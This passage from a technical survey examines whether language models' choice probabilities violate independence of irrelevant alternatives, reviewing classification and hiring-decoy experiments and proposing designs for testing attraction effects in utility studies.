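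Jev gives slightly different answers to identical calls, so the odds would appear to move even if the added option had no effect. Averaging the shifts over all texts would remove the noise, but it would also hide real shifts that go in opposite directions for different texts. Averaging their absolute sizes would count noise as an effect. Rajput and colleagues therefore ran each menu twice and calculated

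$$y = (\Delta L)^2 - \frac{n_3^2 + n_2^2}{2}$$

Here ΔL is the observed change in the log-odds, n<sub>3</sub> is the difference between the two identical runs with three options, and n<sub>2</sub> is the difference between the two identical runs with two options. If the noise in a single run has variance v<sub>3</sub> with three options and v<sub>2</sub> with two, it adds v<sub>3</sub> + v<sub>2</sub> to the expected value of (ΔL)². The expected values of n<sub>3</sub>² and n<sub>2</sub>² are 2v<sub>3</sub> and 2v<sub>2</sub>, so subtracting half their sum removes the noise's contribution on average. The average of y then estimates the squared systematic shift, and its square root gives the shift's typical size in nats. For example, an observed shift of 0.27 with noise of 0.16 would leave a systematic shift of √(0.27² − 0.16²) ≈ 0.22.

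The table shows the results for the two sets of customer messages. A positive average shift favours the correct label.

| Added option | Typical systematic shift, banking and everyday requests | Average shift when listed last | Banking texts whose top choice changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated label | 0.20, 0.23 | +0.05 | 5.6% |
| Random label from the same set | 0.20, 0.21 | +0.03 | 5.8% |
| Label similar to the correct one | 0.31, 0.26 | +0.01 | 5.3% |
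| Label similar to the wrong one | 0.32, 0.24 | +0.10 | 5.4% |
| Paraphrase of the wrong one | 0.52, 0.43 | +0.36 | 14.7% |

All ten systematic shifts were statistically significant. The corresponding noise was 0.15 to 0.17 nats, and repeating an identical call changed the top choice in about 1% of cases. A shift of 0.3 nats would move a probability of 70% to about 63% or 76%, which rarely changes the answer but matters to anyone who acts only when a probability passes a fixed threshold.

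Most of the typical shifts are much larger than the average ones because the direction varied from text to text. A label similar to the wrong answer drew probability mainly from that answer, as in the earlier example of the two buses. Similar labels and paraphrases caused larger shifts when they came first in the list. Jev showed almost no overall preference for the first option, which is further evidence that a model can violate IIA without a strong position bias.

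The results with unrelated labels also suggest that Jev violates regularity, the condition that adding an option never makes an existing one more likely. The labels took at most 0.1% of the probability, so if adding one shifts the odds between the original two options, one of those two must have become more likely. For example, a shift of 0.2 nats in the log-odds turns a 60–40 split into about 65–35. Rajput and colleagues left a formal test of regularity to future work, but a systematic shift of this size is hard to explain in any other way. If Jev does violate regularity, no random-utility model with fixed distributions can fit its probabilities.

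### Paraphrases and long lists

The paraphrase test compares two predictions about adding a copy of an option to the menu. Luce's axiom predicts that the copy takes probability from all options in proportion to their original probabilities, while elimination by aspects predicts that it takes probability only from the option it copies. The table shows the average probabilities for 547 texts and the two predictions, which are calculated from the first row.

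| | Correct label | Wrong label | Its paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the addition | 65.6% | 34.4% | – |
| Luce's axiom | 49% | 26% | 26% |
| Elimination by aspects | 65.6% | 17.2% | 17.2% |
| Observed | 64.0% | 23.6% | 12.4% |

The correct label kept almost all its probability, roughly as elimination by aspects predicts. But the paraphrase received only about a third of the probability it shared with the original wrong label, instead of half. The log-odds of the correct label against the original wrong label rose by 0.37 nats, about midway between the predictions of elimination by aspects and Luce's axiom. The log-odds of the correct label against the wrong label and its paraphrase together fell by only 0.11 nats, much less than the 0.69 that Luce's axiom predicts. Jev therefore treated the paraphrase as a substitute for the original wrong label, but usually an inferior one.

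Rajput and colleagues also lengthened the list in steps, keeping the correct label and its rival in the first two places. When the added labels were unrelated, the typical shift was 0.26 nats at four options, 0.68 at 32 and 1.02 at 255. Related labels had a smaller effect, reaching 0.80 nats at 255 options. A shift of 1 nat could lower a probability of 70% to 46% or raise it to 86%.

Adding unrelated options also shifted the odds against the correct label in lists of 16 or more. With 255 options, the average shift was −0.31 nats, and accuracy fell from 85.3% to 81.4%. The effect was limited to options within one question. Adding up to 128 unrelated yes-or-no questions to the same call changed the average probability of the correct label by less than 0.1 percentage points.

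In classification, some of these changes could be reasonable, because a list of labels helps to define each one. For example, "card not working" covers a failed contactless payment unless the list also includes "contactless not working". Adding that label narrows the meaning of "card not working", so its odds against a third label, such as "payment declined", may reasonably fall. Adding a clearly inferior portfolio to a menu does not redefine the other options in this way, unless the model treats it as information about the market. Although the Jev results are strong evidence that the probabilities depend on the list, they are therefore weak evidence about whether preferences are stable.

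### Scoring options separately

Rajput and colleagues compared Jev with two smaller models, Kev-4B and the language model Qwen3.5-4B-Base. Kev-4B scores each option separately and converts the scores to probabilities. For Qwen3.5-4B-Base, the team listed the options in a prompt and read off the probability of each option's name. The accuracy figures cover only texts for which Jev had rated both labels plausible.

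| | Kev-4B | Jev | Qwen3.5-4B-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical shift from one added option | 0.01–0.03 nats | 0.20–0.52 nats | 0.70–1.10 nats |
| Accuracy with two options | 74.7% | 72.9% | 54.9% |
| Accuracy with 255 options, unrelated padding | 57.8% | 62.7% | 49.7% |

Kev-4B's odds hardly changed, as expected, because it judges each option without seeing the others. When the team added a paraphrase, the correct label lost probability, and Kev-4B behaved much as Luce's axiom predicts. The odds changed most with the prompt that lists all the options, which is closest to the way researchers ask language models about outcomes. But with two options, Qwen3.5-4B-Base was only slightly more accurate than guessing, so its large shifts may not be typical of a capable chat model.

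The team then asked Jev a separate yes-or-no question about each option. The ratio between two options' "yes" probabilities now moved by at most 0.02 nats when other options were added to the list. But choosing the option with the highest "yes" probability was 8.7 percentage points less accurate than asking the ordinary question, and with 128 options the gap was 15.6 points. Ties between options did not explain the loss. Comparing the options evidently made Jev more accurate, but it also made Jev's odds depend on the list.

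*Prism-1* (2026), which describes another model that scores options separately, explains why this conflict is hard to avoid. By Luce's theorem, a system satisfies the axiom on every menu only if each option's score depends on that option alone. In the commercial and research systems that the paper compares, adding one irrelevant option shifted between 2 and 10 percentage points of probability among the existing options.

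For studies of outcomes, the equivalent of the yes-or-no format is to have the model rate each outcome in a fresh prompt. This may miss small differences between outcomes. Marks and Vollberg's experiment suggests as much, since the ratings were flat when sums of money were rated one at a time.

### Predicting a long list from pairs

*Rigel-Ladon* (Khan, Tiwari and R, 2026) tested whether answers about pairs can predict answers about longer lists. The team used Laya, an open model with the same kind of input and output as Jev, both as released and after training it further. The task was again classification, this time of support tickets and human resources requests. Each text started with the correct label and one rival, and the team then added other labels one at a time.

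IIA failed in both versions, but here the added options favored the correct label. In the version with further training, the log-odds of the correct label against its rival rose by about 0.16 to 0.41 nats each time the number of options doubled. This seems to conflict with the fall that Rajput and colleagues found in long lists with unrelated padding, but differences in design could explain it. Khan and colleagues used a randomly chosen rival and measured this shift on lists of up to 12 options, while Rajput and colleagues used the strongest wrong answer and texts that were difficult for Jev. With four or eight options, Jev's average shift was also slightly positive.

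A software setting can also cause violations of IIA. The released version of Laya divides its logits by a temperature that depends on the number of options, 1.91 for two and 1.00 for ten. On support tickets, the raw logit gap between the correct label and its rival rose from 5.3 with two options to 6.0 with ten. After the division, the log-odds rose from about 2.8 to 6.0 nats. Most of that increase came from the temperature, so Khan and colleagues compared the raw gaps.

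They also combined the answers about pairs to predict the answers about lists of 12 or 24 options. The predicted accuracy was within 4.7 percentage points of the measured accuracy in every case, but the predicted probability of the correct label was off by 9 to 23 points on average. In 22–38% of the errors on the full lists, the correct label had beaten every other option in pairs.

This test comes closest to using pairwise utilities to predict choices from a larger menu. Results on pairs predicted the model's accuracy well but its probabilities poorly. The test used one family of small classifiers on artificial texts, so the result may not apply to a chat model's preferences among outcomes.

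### Earlier tests with surveys and rankings

Older models had the same problem. In 2022, Johnson tested Google's LaMDA and PaLM on questions from the World Values Survey and noticed that removing one answer changed the relative probabilities of the others (*Measuring the Machine*, 2026). Johnson's example is the question "How important is family in your life?" With all four answers available, a model might give 84% to "very important" and 7% to "not very important". With "not at all important" removed, the figures might become 75% and 15%, even though that answer had received very little probability.

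The odds in this example fall from 12:1 to 5:1, a change of 0.88 nats. Johnson's way of converting scores to probabilities cannot have caused this, so the scores must have depended on the list. The example would also violate regularity, because putting the fourth answer back raises "very important" from 75% to 84%. Johnson describes such violations as repeated but doesn't say how many there were.

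Zhao, Wang and Peng (2024), in *Measuring the Inconsistency of Large Language Models in Preferential Ranking*, had five models rank the four answers to each of 1,140 exam questions, then removed one answer and asked again. They scored the similarity of the two orders on a scale where 100 means identical. The average similarity ranged from 65 to 81 across models when they removed a wrong answer, and from 50 to 66 when they removed the correct one.

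When only the labels changed, for instance from letters to Roman numerals, the similarities were 87 to 93. Removing an answer therefore seems to have disturbed the rankings more than relabeling did, although the comparison is rough because the lists had different lengths. Many of the reversals may also have been between near-ties, since exam questions give a model little reason to rank one wrong answer above another. The rankings don't show how much the odds changed in each reversal.

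### Menu effects and refitted utilities

In all these tests, some odds depended on what else was on the menu, but the sizes of the effects are hard to compare. The added options ranged from inferior portfolios to near-copies, and a shift of a given number of nats means more for an indecisive model than for a decisive one.

None of these tests measured what happens when researchers refit pairwise utilities to a larger pool of outcomes, because they all changed the prompt and refitting changes only the calculation.

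Pairwise misfit does imply a violation of IIA somewhere. Within a menu of three, the log-odds of a over c always equal the log-odds of a over b plus the log-odds of b over c. If every pair had the same odds alone as in the menu of three, the pairwise log-odds would add up in the same way, and the Bradley-Terry model would fit them exactly. In the earlier 60–80–50 case, the pairwise log-odds are 0.41 for a over b and 1.39 for b over c, which add up to 1.79, but the log-odds of a over c are 0. When all three outcomes appear together, the log-odds of at least one pair must therefore change by at least 0.60 nats.

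The reverse is not true, because a model's pairwise choices could fit the Bradley-Terry model perfectly, so that refitting never changed a utility, while adding a third option to the menu changed the odds between the first two by any amount. Gemma 4 comes fairly close to this combination. A single utility function explained 98% of the variation in its log-odds on Buchanan and Foster's main set of portfolio pairs, the best result among the seven open-weight models. It explained 69% on randomly chosen pairs, the second-best result. Yet Gemma 4 had the worst IIA score of all twelve models. We therefore can't infer from a large menu effect how far the utilities would move if the pool changed.

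Buchanan and Foster already have the data for a more relevant test. To score transitivity, they recorded the log-odds for all three pairs in many sets of three portfolios, but they scored only whether the directions of preference were consistent. Checking whether the log-odds add up (A over B plus B over C should equal A over C) would show how far a Bradley-Terry fit has to depart from the measured log-odds, and so how much its utilities could depend on the pool.

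## Decoy, similarity and compromise effects

When an added option changes the odds between the original options, which of them gains can depend on where the new option lies relative to them. Psychologists have found three regular patterns of this kind in human choices, known as context effects.

Suppose a hospital is hiring a nurse and cares equally about experience in clinical decision-making and in patient care. Candidate A has 3 years of experience in decision-making and 6 in patient care, while candidate B has 6 years in decision-making and 3 in patient care. The table shows what experience a third candidate would need to produce each effect.

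| Effect | Newcomer's years (decision-making, patient care) | Relation to A and B | Predicted result | Condition violated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | 6.1 and 2.9 | Almost the same as B | B loses more than A | IIA |
| Attraction | 2 and 5 | Worse than A on both, but better than B on patient care | A wins more often than before | IIA and regularity |
| Compromise | 1 and 8 | More extreme than A | A, now in the middle, gains on B | IIA, and regularity if A wins more often than before |

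The similarity effect is the pattern of the red and blue buses, which Tversky explained in 1972 with elimination by aspects. Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, then tested added options like the one in the second row, which is called a decoy. A is the decoy's target and B is the competitor. People chose the target more often when the decoy was present, although A would have lost the most choices if new options mainly took choices from the options they resemble. Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, added the compromise effect and argued that people look for a choice they can justify, for example because it beats another option outright or avoids extremes.

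The similarity and compromise effects can work against each other. The added option with 1 and 8 years is more similar to A than to B, which should make A less likely to be chosen, but it also makes A the middle option, which should make A more likely to be chosen.

Later research has questioned how widely the attraction effect occurs in people. Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014) argued that it largely depends on showing the attributes as numbers, and Yang and Lynn (2014) also reported failures to reproduce it. *Preferential attraction effects with visual stimuli* (2022) cites both among the reasons to doubt the effect's scope. Huber, Payne and Puto (2014) replied that the effect is reliable when experiments keep the main features of the original design. Rath, Srinivasan and Srivastava (2025), in *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making*, describe it as robust in choices about value,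 though visual judgements have given mixed and even reversed results. The effect seems to be small in ordinary shopping. Devine and colleagues (2025) found it in 3.6 million wine purchases from British grocery stores, but it changed preferences by only about 1%. The dispute matters for language models because most outcomes in a utility study have no numerical attributes.

### The hiring study

The most detailed decoy experiment on language models uses the nursing example. In *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, Valkanova and Yordanov (2024) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to act as recruiters for six occupations, including welder and social psychologist. The prompt said the two qualifications were equally important. The models first chose between A and B, then among A, B and a decoy with 2 and 5 years of experience. For two of the occupations, one qualification was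 a university degree instead of years of experience.

Valkanova and Yordanov measured the change in the probability of choosing the target, so any increase violates regularity as well as IIA. They averaged over all six orders of the candidates to reduce the influence of position. They read GPT-3.5's probabilities directly and estimated GPT-4's from 600 answers per menu.

The decoy raised the target's share of choices in all six occupations with GPT-3.5 and in five with GPT-4. The average effect was larger with GPT-4, and all five of its increases were significant at the 1% level. With 600 answers per menu and choices near 50–50, significance at that level requires a rise of at least 7 percentage points, so these five effects were much larger than the one in wine purchases.

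The mechanical engineer was the exception. The target had a PhD and 3 years of experience with design software, the competitor had a bachelor's degree and 6 years, and the decoy had a master's degree and 2 years. This decoy did not significantly change GPT-4's choices, but a decoy with a PhD, like the target, significantly raised the probability that GPT-4 chose the target. Testing only one decoy position can therefore miss the effect.

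Valkanova and Yordanov also tried every combination of qualifications for the added candidate:

- **Worse than one candidate.** Decoys that were worse than the target helped the target, and those that were worse than the competitor helped the competitor. When both qualifications were in years, the effect was strongest for decoys that were worse on both. When one was a degree, it was strongest for decoys with the target's degree.
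- **Worse than both candidates.** These decoys had little influence, as in human experiments. By contrast, the portfolio that Buchanan and Foster added in the tests described earlier was also worse than both of the others, but it shifted the odds considerably.
- **Better than the target but unavailable.** Candidates without a work permit served as "phantom decoys", which the models could see but were not supposed to choose. They also tended to help the target, but less consistently.
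- **More extreme than the target.** Candidates with 1 and 8 years, or with postdoctoral experience and 2 years, helped the target. This compromise effect was strong in GPT-4 and weaker in GPT-3.5.

The target lost probability when the added option was the most balanced of the three, which the paper also counts as a sign of compromise. This is weak evidence, because adding any attractive option lowers the probability of the others, even in a model that satisfies IIA.

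### Does instruction tuning create the effect?

In an earlier study, *Instructed to Bias* (2023), Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues examined whether these biases come from the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They compared pretrained models with versions tuned on instructions or human feedback. The models chose between frying pans, phones, cars or properties described by price and quality, with and without a decoy. The score is the share of answers in which the model chose the target with the decoy present, minus the share without it.

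| Model | Target is the expensive option | Target is the cheaper option |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 DaVinci, pretrained | −0.15 | −0.17 |
| DaVinci-002, tuned | −0.13 | −0.08 |
| DaVinci-003, tuned | −0.02 | 0.08 |
| T5, pretrained | 0.02 | −0.15 |
| Flan-T5, tuned | −0.18 | 0.20 |
| Mistral 7B, pretrained | 0.03 | −0.05 |
| Mistral 7B-Instruct, tuned | 0.24 | −0.03 |
| GPT-4, tuned, with one example in the prompt | 0.38 | 0.05 |

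Itzhak and colleagues conclude that tuning introduces or amplifies human-like biases. Their evidence is much weaker for the decoy effect than for the other two biases they tested, a preference for sure gains and a tendency to accept believable but invalid arguments. Five of the eight decoy scores for the tuned GPT-3, T5 and Mistral models are negative. GPT-4 scored 0.38, a large effect, but the team had no pretrained version of GPT-4 for comparison.

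A simple preference for the last option may also explain part of the apparent increase in the GPT-3 family. The pretrained DaVinci almost always chose the last option. If every order is equally common, a model that always does so picks the target in half of the two-option prompts and a third of the three-option prompts. Its score would be −0.17, close to DaVinci's −0.15 and −0.17. The rise to −0.02 and 0.08 in DaVinci-003 may therefore mostly show that tuning weakened this preference.

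Flan-T5's −0.18 has a different cause. Without a decoy, the model chose the expensive target nearly every time, so its score could hardly rise. When an even more expensive decoy was added, the model sometimes chose it even though the target was better. An experiment can detect attraction only if the model's choices are fairly evenly split without the decoy.

### Later tests

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are now several generations old, and later studies disagree. *A Study of Context Effect in Large Language Models* (Xie, Huang and Busemeyer, 2025) tested several GPT models and found similarity, attraction and compromise effects in all of them. It also found repulsion, in which a decoy lowers the target's share. Attraction and repulsion can both occur in one model if they arise at different decoy positions. The models' maps of these positions differed somewhat from human maps.

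A large pre-registered study found no attraction effect in a language model's choices. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave the model a person's answers to more than 500 questions and had it answer new ones as that person. In one experiment, 501 people and their "digital twins" chose between printers, televisions and phone plans that the team had newly invented. The people chose the target significantly more often when a decoy was present (p = 0.01). The twins chose it slightly less often, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.10).

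Two facts weaken this result as evidence against the earlier findings. The twins chose the targets far more often overall than people did, which left less room for an increase, as with Flan-T5. They were also predicting a particular person's choices rather than stating their own preferences.

Peng and colleagues also report a significant negative compromise effect in the twins. They again measured how often the twins chose the target, comparing menus of two with menus of three. Losing some choices to a reasonable third product is consistent with regularity, so the drop in the target's share doesn't show that the twins avoided the middle option. Comparing the target only with its original competitor would be a better test.

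No one seems to have published an attraction test on current reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering. Evidence on other biases gives little reason to assume that reasoning removes the effect. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) tested four model families on six biases, not including decoys, with reasoning limits of up to 8,192 tokens. Extra reasoning didn't reduce anchoring, the pull of an irrelevant number on an estimate. Most of the other biases were the reverse of the human ones, so human results are also a poor guide to how a decoy would affect a model's choices.

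### Four explanations

**Position bias** is the easiest explanation to rule out. Valkanova and Yordanov found that the order of the candidates strongly influenced GPT-4's choices. In one order for the nursing job, it almost never chose the target without the decoy and almost always chose it with the decoy. But a model that treats A and B alike except for their positions would choose them equally often when averaged over all orders, so the averaged results need another explanation.

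Position bias could more easily produce a false compromise effect. *Fragile Preferences* (2025) found that models comparing résumés in some situations favoured whichever of three options was listed in the middle. If an experiment always lists products from cheapest to most expensive, this bias would look like a preference for moderate prices.

A more reasonable explanation is that the model may infer from the decoy which qualities matter, or what standard to expect, and adjust its choice. In the hiring study, stating that both qualifications were equally important should have limited such inferences, but some choices between A and B were still far from 50–50.

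Phantom decoys, which are better than the target but unavailable, test this explanation more sharply. *Associative Networks in Decision Making* (2026) describes a model in which comparisons with other options provide information about an option's value. Beating a decoy raises the target's estimated value, so losing to a phantom decoy should lower it. In the hiring study, however, phantom candidates tended to help the target. A looser version of the explanation could still be right, since a superior candidate might suggest what sort of person the employer wants.

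The effect of the decoy's gender is also hard to explain as a response to information. When Valkanova and Yordanov varied the pronouns, the decoy helped the target in GPT-3.5 only if both had the same gender. A pronoun gives no information about the value of patient care, but sharing one makes two candidates more alike and perhaps easier to compare. GPT-4 showed no such difference overall.

**Imitation** could produce the effect because marketing textbooks typically illustrate it with products that have a price and a quality rating. Peng and colleagues found a similar pattern for the default effect, the tendency to stay with a preselected option. With the original wording of a famous organ-donation study, 88% of the twins remained donors when donation was the default, compared with 61% of the people. In a modified version of a green-energy study, the people showed a default effect and the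 twins didn't. Peng and colleagues suggest that the organ-donation study is better represented in the model's training data.

Models can also copy biases that a text describes as biases. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) gave GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 the abstracts of three papers on loss aversion. The models showed more loss aversion when the paper reported more of it. But they were instructed to answer using only the information provided, which accounts for some of this copying.

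A warning might therefore strengthen the decoy effect. Valkanova and Yordanov added a detailed explanation of the effect, with an example and advice on avoiding it. On average, this made no significant difference. In GPT-4, it reduced or reversed the effect for the house cleaner and the social psychologist, and slightly increased it for the other occupations.

**Context-dependent valuation** means that the decoy changes how the model weighs the original options. One possible mechanism is ranking, where each candidate scores a point for every rival it beats on each qualification. Without a decoy, A and B each score 1. With the decoy at 2 and 5 years, A scores 3 and B scores 2, because A beats the decoy on both qualifications and B beats it on only one. With the extreme candidate at 1 and 8, all three score 2, so A gains nothing from being in the middle. *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention,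 and Aggregation over Attributes* (2026) proves a similar result for a choice rule based on ranks, which can produce attraction but not compromise.

Ranking alone cannot explain GPT-4's choices, because GPT-4 showed both effects. It also fails to explain the mechanical engineer case, where a decoy with the same degree as the target had more effect than a decoy with a lower degree, even though it gave the target fewer wins. Ease of comparison explains this case better, because the target and the same-degree decoy both have PhDs and differ only in experience.

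The next table lists controls that would help to separate the four explanations.

| Explanation | Control | Result if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| Position bias | Use every order and swap the labels | The effect disappears on average |
| Information | State the importance of each attribute and the quality of each option in every prompt | The effect shrinks or disappears |
| Imitation | Use invented attributes and an unfamiliar layout | The effect shrinks or disappears |
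| Context-dependent valuation | Apply all of these controls together | The effect remains |

Every such experiment should also move the decoy from A's side to B's. Both menus then have three options, so the number of options can't explain a difference between them. The hiring study passed this test, and its results are hard to attribute to position alone. But its layout was close to the textbook one, so it doesn't show whether the effect would occur with other kinds of options.

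### Decoys among outcomes

None of the three effects can occur when each pair of outcomes gets its own prompt. They can occur in formats that show more outcomes together, such as rankings, lists that the model rates together, and best-worst choices, in which the model sees a few outcomes and names the best and the worst. Pools often contain natural decoys because researchers like to include several quantities of the same good. In a menu with 60 giraffes saved, 50 giraffes saved and two people saved, saving 50 giraffes could act as a decoy for saving 60.

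Random menus dilute this effect. Suppose a pool of 150 outcomes includes five quantities of each good, and each best-worst menu has four outcomes. A menu with the largest quantity of a good will also include a smaller quantity of it about 8% of the time. If each such decoy moved the log-odds by 0.4 nats, the average shift would be about 0.03 nats. A ranking of the whole pool doesn't dilute the effect in this way, because it always includes the smaller quantities.

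Position bias also returns with long lists. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) found that models favoured early options more as lists grew, and with 160 options most models' answers clustered near the front. Reversing the option numbers didn't remove the bias, so it came mainly from the order of the options.

Researchers can use the model's pairwise choices to define a decoy as an outcome that loses to the target nearly every time but has a fair chance against the competitor. This definition doesn't require listed attributes, which most free-text outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak", lack. If the target is a kayak and the competitor is \$400, a kayak with a scratched hull might lose to the undamaged one in 98% of answers and still beat \$400 in 40%. Similarly, \$380 could be a decoy for \$400.

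The experiment would start from a target and a competitor that the model chooses about equally often, and use at least four menus in fresh prompts:

1. the kayak and \$400
2. the kayak, \$400 and the scratched kayak
3. the kayak, \$400 and \$380
4. the kayak, \$400 and something worse than both, such as a broken umbrella

Comparing the odds of the kayak against \$400 in the second and third menus tests for attraction. The fourth menu tests whether any poor option has the same effect. Comparing the kayak's probability in the first two menus tests regularity. To test for similarity, researchers could replace the decoy with a canoe that the model likes about as much as the kayak.

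The prompts should describe the kayak as new and undamaged in every menu. Otherwise the model might infer from the scratched kayak that the other is in good condition, and a preference based on that information would look like an attraction effect. Researchers should also present the options in every order and label them randomly.

If n answers in each menu are either the kayak or the \$400, the difference in log-odds between two menus has a standard error of about 2.8/√n. With 20 answers that is 0.63 nats, too large to detect most effects, while with 400 it is 0.14. One pair would be weak evidence about a whole pool, so the answers would be better spread over many pairs. The decoys could come from the ladders that Ajayi and colleagues built, which already contain weaker and stronger versions of the same outcomes.

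The compromise effect is harder to test because it requires outcomes on a recognisable scale, such as three levels of the same tax. There is no obvious middle option between a kayak and \$400, for example.
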